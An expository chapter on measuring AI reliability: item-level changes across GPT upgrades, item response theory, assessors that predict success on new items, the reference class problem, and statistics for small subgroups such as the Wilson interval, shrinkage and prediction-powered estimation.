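Wording also affects simpler tasks. According to *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026), Dong and colleagues found in 2026 that versions of GPT-4o followed instructions less accurately when the prompts were paraphrased. Xu and Wu instead kept the wording fixed and changed the model.

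### What an upgrade does to individual items

A company that builds on a commercial model has to move to a newer version when the vendor retires the old one. The new version may fail on some items that the old one handled correctly, even if its average score is higher.

Milletarì and Kundu found a mixture of this kind after one model, Qwen-3.8-27b, was trained further on Thinkingbox. The training raised the mean pass rate in all five business areas. Of the 507 tasks, 291 had a higher pass rate afterwards, 126 a lower one and 90 the same. Many of these differences are noise, since each rate came from only 20 runs. In banking support, where the mean rose most (from 48% to 62%), 46 of 104 tasks changed by more than their margin of error, and about five would be expected to by chance. Across the benchmark, the gain was clear in the mean but not statistically significant in pass@5 (the chance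 of at least one success in five runs), and it almost vanished in pass@20. The training seems mostly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do.

Xu and Wu used more runs and a stricter test. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public items: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard and 300 prompts from IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Each model answered each item 50 times with the same settings, for a total of 135,000 responses. A tester needs about 60 runs of each model, slightly more than Xu and Wu used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 70% on one item.

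A change in an item's success rate counted as reliable if it was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. For each item, Fisher's exact test gave the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. Because hundreds of items were tested, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction was then applied to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%.

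To check the whole procedure, they pooled the 100 results for each item, split them at random between two imaginary models and ran the classification again. They did this 1,000 times. For every benchmark and upgrade, the procedure flagged no items in at least 95% of the repetitions, so sampling noise can't explain the changes below.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in mean (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse | Total changed |
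| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 19.7% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 24.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 15.6% |
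| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 24.0% |

In every row, between 12% and 24% of items changed reliably, some for the better and some for the worse. A company that looked only at the mean would have accepted all six rows where it rose, although 4.4% to 8.3% of the items in each got reliably worse.

The 20-point threshold has little effect on these figures. Lowering it to 10 points raises the total in any row by at most two percentage points, largely because 50 runs are seldom enough to establish a smaller change. The method leaves between 7.6% and 24.7% of items undecided, depending on the row, so the table probably omits some real changes.

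One run per item would have been a poor substitute for repeated runs. Xu and Wu drew one response at random for each item and model and looked for items that had flipped between right and wrong. Across the nine rows, the full data showed 457 reliable changes. The single responses flipped in the same direction in 207 of these cases, flipped in the opposite direction in 18, and did not flip in 232. They flipped 396 times in total, so only 207 of the 396 flips matched a reliable change in the same direction.

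How much the latest upgrade hurt instruction following depends on how strictly the grader treats format. IFBench has a strict score, which checks the response as written, and a loose score, which checks it again after cleaning up surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04, so almost all of the decline was in formatting. This may break a program that reads the model's output, even though a person reading the same answer might not notice. Xu and Wu used the strict score to classify items, so some of the 13.3% that got worse in this upgrade may have changed only in format.

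The percentages don't apply to every workload, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which change was possible. They tried 30 items from each of eleven candidates and required that at least one model succeed between 10% and 90% of the time on at least 35% of the items. The three benchmarks they chose had shares of 43%, 70% and 57%. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which are more widely used, did not qualify, with 27% and 7%. If both versions almost always handle a company's requests correctly, the company should expect far fewer changes.

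The timing of the tests is another possible weakness. Xu and Wu collected all the responses from one model before starting on the next, over about two weeks, so any change in OpenAI's serving software during that time would look like a difference between models. The random reshuffling can't detect that. They also tested only OpenAI's models, using single questions rather than long tasks, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra, which is in DMAIC-Bench, so measuring that model's item-level regressions would require new tests.

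## Can success on a new case be predicted before the system is run?

Repeated runs measure reliability on a case the tester already has. A customer's next request is a new case, and the shop would like to predict whether the assistant will handle it correctly before letting it try. Suppose a forecast sorts 1,000 requests into 600 on which the assistant succeeds 95% of the time and 400 on which it succeeds 60% of the time. The assistant would fail on about 190 requests if it handled all 1,000, but on about 30 if staff handled the 400 riskier ones.

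### Item response theory

Educational testers developed item response theory for exams. It gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and it computes the chance of success from the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination.

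Suppose the shop's assistant has an ability (θ) of 1, and declining a late return has a difficulty (b) of 0.5 and a discrimination (a) of 1.5. Then a(θ − b) = 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.75)), or about 68%. The table adds a harder item and an upgraded assistant.

| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance at ability 1 | Chance at ability 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decline a late return | 0.5 | 1.5 | 68% | 82% |
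| Untangle a double charge | 2.0 | 0.8 | 31% | 40% |

A tester estimates these numbers by collecting the passes and failures of many models on many items and finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most probable. A new model then needs to answer only some of the items. The tester uses those answers to estimate the model's ability, θ, and the formula to predict its success on the rest. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that these formulas fit AI benchmark data well, and that decisions based on 50 adaptively chosen questions can be as accurate as those based on giving every model thousands of questions.

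The customer's request is not one of those items, so it has no estimated difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that most versions of item response theory therefore can't predict results on new items. They name one exception, a version that estimates an item's difficulty from its features.

### When one ability is not enough

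In the table, the upgrade raises the chance of success on both items. This has to happen when each model has a single ability, θ, because p rises with θ on every item whose discrimination is positive. So if one model is better than another on any such item, it is better on all of them. But in every comparison of GPT versions that Xu and Wu made, performance reliably improved on some items and reliably declined on others.

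Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the single-ability assumption one item at a time. They ranked six Qwen3 models by overall performance on a benchmark and ran each model 20 times on every item. They flagged an item if a stronger model succeeded on it less often than a weaker one, by more than chance would explain. If success rose with overall strength, the test should flag no more than about 5% of items. It flagged 8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 56% on the science benchmark GPQA. With two other groups of six models, the figures were 4% and 7% for MATH and 48% and 58% for GPQA. A single ability therefore seems to describe performance on MATH fairly well but performance on GPQA badly.

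Some flags come from faulty items rather than real differences in what models are good at. Hu and colleagues inspected flagged items and found faults in content and scoring. A stronger model may well do worse on an item whose answer key is wrong.

The latent space item response model allows for such reversals. It gives every model and every item a position on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

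log(p/(1 − p)) = θ + β − d

β is the item's easiness, which is its difficulty with the sign reversed, and d is the distance between model and item. Suppose two models have the same ability and two items are equally easy, so that θ + β is 2 in every case. The first model is 0.5 away from item A and 3 away from item B, and the second model is the other way round. The first model's chance of success is 82% on A and 27% on B, while the second's is 27% on A and 82% on B. A model with only one ability would give both of them the same chance on both items.

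Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, fitted this formula to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Items with the same correct answer were often close together on the map. In a task called Web of Lies, one model was right on all 122 items whose correct answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose correct answer was "No". Another model did the reverse. These results are consistent with each model giving the same answer every time, but the records show only whether each answer was correct.

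The researchers then added a term for how much better or worse each model does depending on which answer is correct, and ranked the models with and without it. Two models had 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. Leaving out the term moved the first model from 396th to 814th place and the second from 344th to 97th. Across all the models, the median move was 61 places.

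The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. When Luo and colleagues let the effect of the correct answer differ from task to task, the same two models came 615th and 229th after the adjustment. In a separate test, they scored 17 models both by the letter of the chosen option and by its full text. Adjusting the letter-based ranking for the models' tendencies to choose particular letters lowered its correlation with the text-based ranking from 0.98 to 0.88. Someone choosing a model would do better to score it in the way it will be used than to correct a score obtained in another way.

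The map improves prediction a little. For 100 of the models, the researchers hid about a tenth of the results and predicted them from the rest, with and without the map. Both sets of predictions accounted for the task and the correct answer. Using the map reduced the average squared error from 0.112 to 0.105. But all of these models and items were already in the data, and a new request has no position on the map until some models have answered it.

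### Rating what an item demands

To predict success on an item that no model has tried, a tester needs some description of the item. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 guides for scoring items, each with a scale from 0 to "5 or more", and called the method ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The guides cover how much an item demands of abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the social sciences, as well as how unusual it is and how much material it contains. They used GPT-4o to apply the guides to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

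A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To limit distortion from other demands, the researchers use only items on which no other demand exceeds the level they are measuring. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales. It will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is well above its second ability. The ratings also give a reason for the failure, which a single difficulty number cannot do. Unlike difficulties in item response theory, the demand ratings don't depend on which other models took the test.

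Choosing the scales in advance is a judgement, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version that every such list of abilities reflects a culture. The alternative is to extract abilities statistically from the scores of many models. The supplement cites one analysis that found three underlying abilities and another that found only one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that these extracted abilities are often proxies for model size. Kearns's method lets size influence the abilities but keeps the two separate, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar sets of tasks better than an existing method based on size and performance trends. But it predicts average scores, so it wouldn't help the shop with a single request.

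### Training a separate predictor

An assessor is a separate program that predicts whether a particular system will succeed on a particular item. A tester runs the system on many items, records each item's features and result, and trains the assessor to predict the result from the features. The assessor can be as simple as a weighted sum of features. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which built assessors for entries to a contest between groups of AI agents, notes that the weights would change if the mix of test items changed. An assessor trained on one kind of request may therefore work poorly on another.

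Zhou and colleagues tested how well three kinds of assessor could predict the success of 15 language models. The first used the demand ratings plus a rating of how hard it is to guess the answer, the second used embeddings of the questions, and the third was a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success directly from the question. They tested each assessor on new items from familiar tasks, and on tasks and whole benchmarks they had left out of its training.

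| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Further-trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The figures are AUROC values, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. AUROC is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the system passed than to a randomly chosen item it failed, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does predicting the system's average score for every item. The forecast at the start of this section, which separated 600 safe requests from 400 risky ones, has an AUROC of 0.77. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings sort items about as well as that forecast, and the embeddings do no better than chance.

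The shop also needs the probabilities to be accurate. An assessor is calibrated if, for example, the system succeeds on about 80% of the items to which the assessor gives an 80% chance of success. For the assessor based on demand ratings, the average gap between forecast and result was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. For the further-trained language model, it was about 4, 8 and 12 points. The language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model assessed. Once the demand ratings existed, the assessor based on them took four seconds on a laptop chip.

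These results are encouraging, but prediction will probably work less well for the shop. Easy comparisons, such as a simple language question against a hard chemistry problem, raise an AUROC calculated over 20 benchmarks. One shop's requests are more alike, so they provide fewer easy comparisons. Some of the predictive power also comes from an item's format, length and familiarity, which vary less within a shop than across benchmarks.

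Success was also harder to predict for the strongest model in the study. OpenAI's o1 had an AUROC of 0.85 on familiar tasks but 0.71 on new benchmarks, while the older GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think this is largely because the test has too few items hard enough to make the best models fail. Models have improved a good deal since o1, so this shortage is probably a bigger problem now.

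Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. In the preprint, the AUROC for predicting GPT-4o's success is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. The 88% may therefore be an AUROC rather than the share of predictions that were correct.

Other researchers have begun to reuse the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them as inputs to assessors that estimate the risk of a bad answer before the model writes anything.

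### Asking the system itself

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to ask the system how likely it is to succeed. *PIE* (2025) distinguishes predicting success before an answer exists from judging confidence in an answer the system has already given. Predicting beforehand doesn't require running the system on the case, but it is harder because there is no answer to examine.

*RPRA* (2026) tested whether models could predict, from the question alone, the score that another language model, acting as judge, would give their answers. Results varied widely between datasets. Giving each model a "report card" listing the score it had most often received on each dataset helped the small models match a question to their own strengths and weaknesses. An assessor also learns from such records of past performance.

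*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well language models estimate the probability of an outcome for an individual without seeing any solved examples. When models rated their own skill at a task from its description, the ratings were a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance. Models that predicted one fact about the people in a dataset well often did not do as well on another fact about the same people. Their probabilities for individuals were also usually poorly calibrated.

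The probabilities were still useful, because in many of the tasks the models were more accurate when their probabilities were more extreme. An operator could use this to decide which cases to pass to a person. With enough past results, the operator could also correct the probabilities. If a model has been right in only 75% of the cases where it gave a probability of 90%, the operator can read 90% as 75%, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones.

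Text that a model produces while working on a problem may be more informative. AI Evaluation Digest describes a preprint that trains assessors to read the reasoning from one run and predict how consistent the model would be on reruns. This could replace many reruns, but the tester still has to run the model once.

The shop cannot tell from these results whether to ask the assistant or train an assessor. Zhou and colleagues compared three predictors, but the models' own confidence was not one of them, and the studies of self-prediction used other tasks.

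### One person belongs to many groups

When a model estimates the chance that something will happen to a person, it is hard to say what the right answer would be. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether Ana, who is 74 and lives alone, will be readmitted within a month of going home. Last year it discharged 1,000 patients, with these readmissions (the numbers are invented):

| | Lives alone | Lives with others |
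| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 or over | 110 of 250 (44%) | 40 of 250 (16%) |
| Under 70 | 40 of 250 (16%) | 10 of 250 (4%) |

Ana's risk is 20% if the hospital uses the rate for all patients, 30% if it uses the rate for patients over 70, and 44% if it uses the rate for patients over 70 who live alone. She also has kidney disease. Of the 12 patients over 70 who lived alone and had kidney disease, 3 came back (25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 57%). Each rate is correct for its group. If the hospital keeps adding facts, it will end up with a group that contains only Ana. That group's rate will be either 0% or 100%, and nobody can know which in advance.

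This is the reference class problem. One traditional answer is to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics, which here would be the patients over 70 who live alone. But this rule doesn't always pick out one group. If the hospital had good data on patients over 70 with kidney disease and on patients over 70 who live alone, but too few patients who belonged to both groups, the rule would not determine which group to use.

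In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek separates the question of whether Ana has a single true probability of readmission from the question of which probability the hospital should act on. He argues that the reference class problem affects all the main theories of probability, not just those that define it as frequency, which is where people often place the blame. The only theories that escape it say so little about probability that they leave it unclear why anyone should be guided by it. Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, 44% is the probability of readmission given that a patient is over 70 and lives alone, and Ana need not also have a probability of her own.

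In *On Individual Risk* (2017), the statistician Philip Dawid reviews the main ways of defining a person's risk. Some start from the rate in a group and apply it to the individual. Others start with a forecast for each individual and use groups to test the forecasts, for instance by checking whether 30% of the people given a 30% forecast were readmitted. Dawid makes some practical suggestions but concludes that individual risk remains elusive.

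Two forecasters can both pass this check and still give the same patient different forecasts. Suppose one looks only at age and gives 30% to patients of 70 or over and 10% to the rest. The other looks only at living arrangements and gives 30% to patients who live alone and 10% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated on the hospital's data. For a 75-year-old who lives with his daughter, the first gives 30% and the second gives 10%.

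### Forecasts that survive testing

Computer scientists have responded by asking for something weaker than the true probability. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021), Dwork, Kim and colleagues ask whether a forecaster's probabilities could have produced the observed outcomes. A tester uses the forecast probabilities to simulate an outcome for each patient, then looks for a test that distinguishes the simulated outcomes from the real ones. The age-based forecaster fails because its forecasts imply about 75 readmissions, give or take about 14, among the 250 patients over 70 who live alone, but 110 of them were readmitted.

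A forecaster that used the four rates in the table would pass any test that uses only those four groups, but it might fail a test that also uses kidney disease. Passing therefore depends on which tests people can run. Stricter versions of the definition let the tests also use the forecasts or inspect the forecasting program. The same approach leads to guarantees across many overlapping groups. The approach doesn't require Ana to have a true probability, and a forecaster could pass every available test even if some unmeasured fact about her health had already determined the outcome.

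*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes a way to resolve disagreements between forecasters by comparing their forecasts with observed rates. If two forecasts for a group differ by 20 points, the observed rate must be at least 10 points away from one of them. For example, among patients over 70 who live with others, an age-based forecaster predicts 30%, a household-based forecaster predicts 10%, and the observed rate is 16%. The age-based forecaster is off by more, so it changes its forecast for this group to 16%. The household-based forecaster makes the same change for patients under 70 who live alone. The two forecasters now differ by 6 points in these groups, and another round of corrections removes that difference.

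Each correction reduces the forecaster's squared error, so the process must stop after a limited number of steps. Roth and colleagues conclude that two forecasters who agree on the data can't both keep using forecasts that differ substantially for many people, because the disagreement shows where at least one of them is wrong. They accept that individual probabilities are unknowable, but show that people can still use evidence to challenge estimates of them. This depends on having enough data about the people on whom the forecasters disagree.

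Forecasts can agree and still be wrong. In this example, both forecasters gave Ana 30% from the start, so the procedure never examined her group, whose observed rate was 44%. Comparing the two forecasters would not reveal that error, but the hospital could find it by testing the forecasts on more groups.

### Rerunning the system does not rerun the person

Suppose the hospital asks a language model 100 times whether Ana will be readmitted, and it answers "yes" in 70 of the runs. The 70% describes how this configuration responds to this description of Ana. Setting the temperature to zero might raise it to 100% without any change in Ana's health. If the model instead gave a risk of 20% in all 100 runs, the hospital would know that the model was consistent but would have no evidence that 20% was a good forecast.

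The refund request differs from Ana's case because its correct answer exists before the assistant starts. An assessor's forecast for the request also depends on which group the assessor places it in, such as items with similar demand ratings, and two calibrated assessors could disagree. But the tester can run the request 100 times, grade the results and see which assessor was closer. A forecast for Ana can't be checked this way because she will go home from this hospital stay only once.

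Her case still has a per-item success rate, but nobody can work it out until the month is over. If she is readmitted, the model was right in 70% of its runs, and if she isn't, it was right in 30%. Writing r for her risk, the expected success rate is

0.7r + 0.3(1 − r).

This is 48% if the hospital uses the 44% rate for patients over 70 who live alone, and 42% if it uses the 30% rate for all patients over 70. More runs would make the estimate of 0.7 more precise but would not improve the hospital's estimate of r. To improve that, the hospital has to follow what happens to other patients, and the outcomes in a group of 12 are consistent with a very wide range of rates.

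## How is performance measured in subgroups with few examples?

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring and reporting a system's performance separately for each subgroup. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known example. It tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. One of them, the program described earlier, made far more errors on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

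*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers behind the audit built their own collection of face photos, because women with darker skin made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the two existing collections they examined. They took the new photos from the parliamentary websites of three African and three Nordic countries. The programs made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or on people with darker skin overall, so a breakdown by gender alone or skin tone alone would have understated the problem. Follow-up work found that the audit had led the companies to address the gaps. One company later announced that it would stop developing systems that analyse faces, and another said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments.

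Face recognition is a different task, in which a program decides whether two photos show the same person. A false negative misses a true match, and a false positive matches two different people. NIST has published both error rates by group since 2019, when its first such report covered nearly 200 algorithms, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. Overall accuracy has improved since then. In a set of slides, NIST researcher Grother shows broad gains for one developer between 2017 and 2026 and warns of the risk of using old algorithms.

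Face recognition error rates still differ between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (results table dated March 2025) compares false positives across 50 groups defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. False negatives depend heavily on the photo, so poor lighting of dark-skinned people, or a camera not adjusted for very tall people, can create a gap. False positives differ between groups even in good photos, which can happen when the training images include too few people from a group. For these comparisons, NIST sets each algorithm to wrongly match 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. If the rate for one group were ten times higher, a search through photos of 100,000 other people from that group would produce about 30 false matches instead of 3, provided the search works by comparing pairs of photos.

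Such errors can have serious consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition as of March 2026. It also reports that regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

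For language models, the subgroups are often speakers of different languages. When testers have no good test in a language, they usually translate an English one. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, checked this practice by running 29 models on machine-translated MMLU questions and on tests written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ ranged from 0.89, for school-style exam questions, to 0.51, for questions about Swedish people and events. Ignoring ties, this means the two tests ranked about one in 18 pairs of models in opposite orders in the first case and about one in four in the second. The format may explain part of that disagreement, because only the Swedish facts test asked for open-ended answers. But a shop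 that used a translated test to choose an assistant for Swedish customers could easily pick the wrong one, particularly if the customers ask about local matters.

### Choosing groups, data and measures

Testers have to choose groups before they can compute results for them. (Finding groups that nobody has thought to name takes other methods.) Barocas and colleagues distinguish social categories, such as race and gender, from observable properties, such as skin tone, hairstyle and glasses. Social categories matter because many of the most disadvantaged groups in society are racial or gender groups, but the tester has to find out who belongs to which category. People can report this themselves if the tester can ask them. Guessing from a photo or relying on official documents may give the wrong answer, and it imposes a label that the person might reject. Observable properties avoid some of these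 difficulties, but testers can't use a result for people with short hair as a result for men.

The tester also needs data about each group. Barocas and colleagues compare four sources.

| Source | Main advantage | Main drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An existing dataset | Quick and cheap | Often has few people from small groups and no group labels; testers can rarely contact the people in it |
| The web | Testers can pick sites that cover each group | People have usually not agreed to this use; testers must add the labels |
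| Records of the system in use | Reflects real users and conditions | May include few people from small groups; causes are hard to separate |
| New data from participants | Testers can recruit enough people, ask about group membership, get consent and pay them | Slow and expensive |

The last source gives testers the most control, but it puts the greatest burden on people whom the system may already serve badly, because testers need many participants from small groups. Some members of those groups may not want an evaluation at all, since data that links people to their race or disability can be misused to harm them. Publishing the data lets others check the results, but also lets them build systems that harm the same people. Gender Shades restricted its photos to non-commercial use, so companies could not use them to test their own products. Even where a law requires results by group, someone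 has to weigh these risks.

The choice of measure determines which harms the evaluation can detect. Suppose a company uses face recognition to open its office door. A false positive lets in a stranger, which harms the company, while a false negative shuts out an employee. If the tester reports only false positives, the results won't show that the door keeps rejecting employees from one group. The same gap can look large or small depending on how the tester expresses it. If the false negative rate is 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people, the gap is nine percentage points, but non-binary employees are ten times as likely to be locked out.

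### What 20 examples can show

Suppose the shop's assistant has an overall success rate of 92%, and a tester finds 20 requests in Polish. The assistant handles 17 of them correctly, so the direct estimate, which uses only that group's own data, is 85%. The earlier formula gives a standard error of 8 points and a 95% interval from 69% to 101%. The upper end exceeds 100%, which is impossible, because the formula is unreliable for samples this small.

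The Wilson interval works better. It includes every true success rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at that true rate. For example, at a true rate of 64%, the standard error for 20 requests is 10.7 points, so the observed 85% is about 1.96 standard errors away. That makes 64% the lower end of the interval, and the upper end is about 95%. The assistant could fail on more than a third of Polish requests, or it could do better in Polish than overall. Narrowing the margin to five points on either side would take about 200 requests.

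Groups become small quickly when a tester combines properties. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample of 5,000 US hospital patients with diabetes, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Four racial or ethnic categories, four age bands and two genders make 32 groups, and nearly half of them had fewer than 25 patients. Testers often leave out groups this small or merge them into a category such as "other", which can hide a problem that affects only those people.

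Counting related examples separately can make a small sample look large. Herlihy and colleagues also reanalysed a test of five commercial speech recognition systems. The test contained 4,282 audio clips but only 105 speakers, or about 41 clips per speaker. Clips from one person tend to have similar error rates, so counting them separately is the same mistake as counting runs as separate items. When the researchers averaged each speaker's clips first, the intervals became much wider. There was still clear evidence that error rates differed by race and by gender, but the evidence of an additional effect for particular combinations of race and gender disappeared.

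### Structured regression

The direct estimate for Hispanic women over 80 uses 6 patients and ignores the other 4,994, many of whom are Hispanic, female or over 80. Structured regression uses them all by estimating each group's result as a sum:

estimate = baseline + race term + age term + gender term + the group's own term

Suppose the measure is the share of patients that an AI system refers for extra care after they leave hospital. In an invented example, the model starts from a baseline of 20%, adds 4 percentage points for patients over 80, subtracts 2 for Hispanic patients and adds 1 for women. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 is then 23%, before adding the term specific to that subgroup. Herlihy and colleagues also included terms for group averages, such as the average number of recent hospital visits.

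They chose the terms that minimise

Σ (estimate − direct estimate)² / d + λ × (sum of the sizes of the terms, ignoring signs).

The first part adds up the squared differences over all the groups, each divided by d, the sampling variance of the direct estimate (its standard error squared), so that noisy groups have less influence. The second part penalizes every term except the baseline, so a group's own term stays at zero unless the group's data differ enough from the rest of the sum to outweigh the penalty. The formula returns the direct estimates when λ is zero and gives every group the same value when λ is very large. The researchers chose λ by repeatedly fitting the formula to nine tenths of the data and checking it on the remaining tenth.

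To measure the gain, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the ground truth, drew 20 samples of 5,000 from them, and compared the estimates with the known results for each group. Structured regression was considerably more accurate than direct estimation, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower on average and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Direct estimation would need roughly 56% more patients to narrow its intervals by 20%, so the six women would count as about nine, which is a useful gain but still a small sample.

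With this method, Herlihy and colleagues could not detect any difference between groups in the false negative rate, here the share of readmitted patients whom the system had failed to refer. They conclude that the samples were too small to show whether a difference existed, so the result is not evidence of equal performance.

### Shrinkage

Structured regression is one form of shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward a value predicted from other groups. Survey statisticians have long used a simpler form called the Fay–Herriot model, which its inventors published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI tests:

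estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

As before, d is the sampling variance of the direct estimate. σ is the spread of the true subgroup values around the prediction. The tester estimates σ from how much more the direct estimates vary than sampling noise would explain.

For the Polish requests, d = 0.85 × 0.15/20 ≈ 0.0064. Suppose the prediction is 92% and σ is 0.05, meaning that the true success rates of groups typically differ from the prediction by about five points. Then γ = 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0064) ≈ 0.28, and the estimate is 0.28 × 85 + 0.72 × 92, or about 90%. The prediction matters less as the number of requests grows, and with enough requests it has almost no effect. If the assistant had scored 85% on 200 requests instead of 20, γ would be 0.80 and the estimate 86.4%.

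If these assumptions are right, the typical error for groups of this size is 8 points for the direct estimate, 5 points for the prediction alone and 4.2 points for the combination. Shrinkage also protects against false alarms like the earlier one, in which the worst of 20 equally good groups scored about 84% by luck. Those groups don't really differ, so σ would be close to zero and every estimate would move almost all the way to the common value.

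The formula can fail when d is a poor estimate. If the assistant had passed all 20 Polish requests, d would be zero and γ would be 1, so the estimate would stay at 100%. Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by pooling information about the variance from all the groups.

### When shrinkage hides a failing group

Suppose the assistant's true success rate in Polish is 70%, and it passes 14 of the 20 requests. The direct estimate is 70%, with a Wilson interval from about 48% to 85%. The interval excludes the predicted 92%, which gives the shop good reason to investigate. But with the same prediction and σ, γ is only 0.19, and the shrunken estimate is about 88%. Its 95% interval, from about 79% to 97%, excludes the true rate. A manager who saw only the shrunken estimate would think the assistant worked almost as well in Polish as in other languages.

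The error comes from assuming that the groups are alike. If σ is 5 points, a group 22 points below the prediction should almost never occur, so the formula attributes most of the shortfall to chance. The assumption may be reasonable for most groups and badly wrong for one, such as speakers of a language that was rare in the training data. Shrinkage reduces the average error over all groups, but it can increase the error for the group that most needs attention. In the speech recognition data, structured regression moved the high error rate for Black men toward the mean, and counting speakers instead of clips moved it further.

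A tester can reduce this danger by reporting the direct estimate and its interval next to the shrunken one, and by testing more items from any group whose direct result is alarming. With 200 Polish requests and a 70% success rate, the shrunken estimate would be 76.5%. A better prediction also helps. If the tester knows that the assistant does worse in languages with little training data, including this in the prediction will move the Polish estimate toward a value below 92%. The shrunken estimate is better for describing dozens of groups at once, but it should not be the only evidence that a particular group is safe.

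### Correcting a cheap grader

Often the shop has plenty of conversations from a small group but can't afford to have people grade them all. A language model can grade every conversation cheaply, though it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered estimation combines its grades with a small random sample of human ones:

estimate = average cheap grade on all items + average of (human grade − cheap grade) on the sample

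Suppose the shop has 1,000 conversations in Polish, and the cheap grader passes 80% of them. Staff grade a random sample of 50 and pass 36 (72%), while the cheap grader passes 42 of the same 50 (84%). The cheap grader's pass rate on the sample is 12 points too high, so the estimate for all 1,000 conversations is 80 − 12 = 68%. This is lower than the staff's 72% because the cheap grader passed more of the sample (84%) than of the full set (80%), which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the rest.

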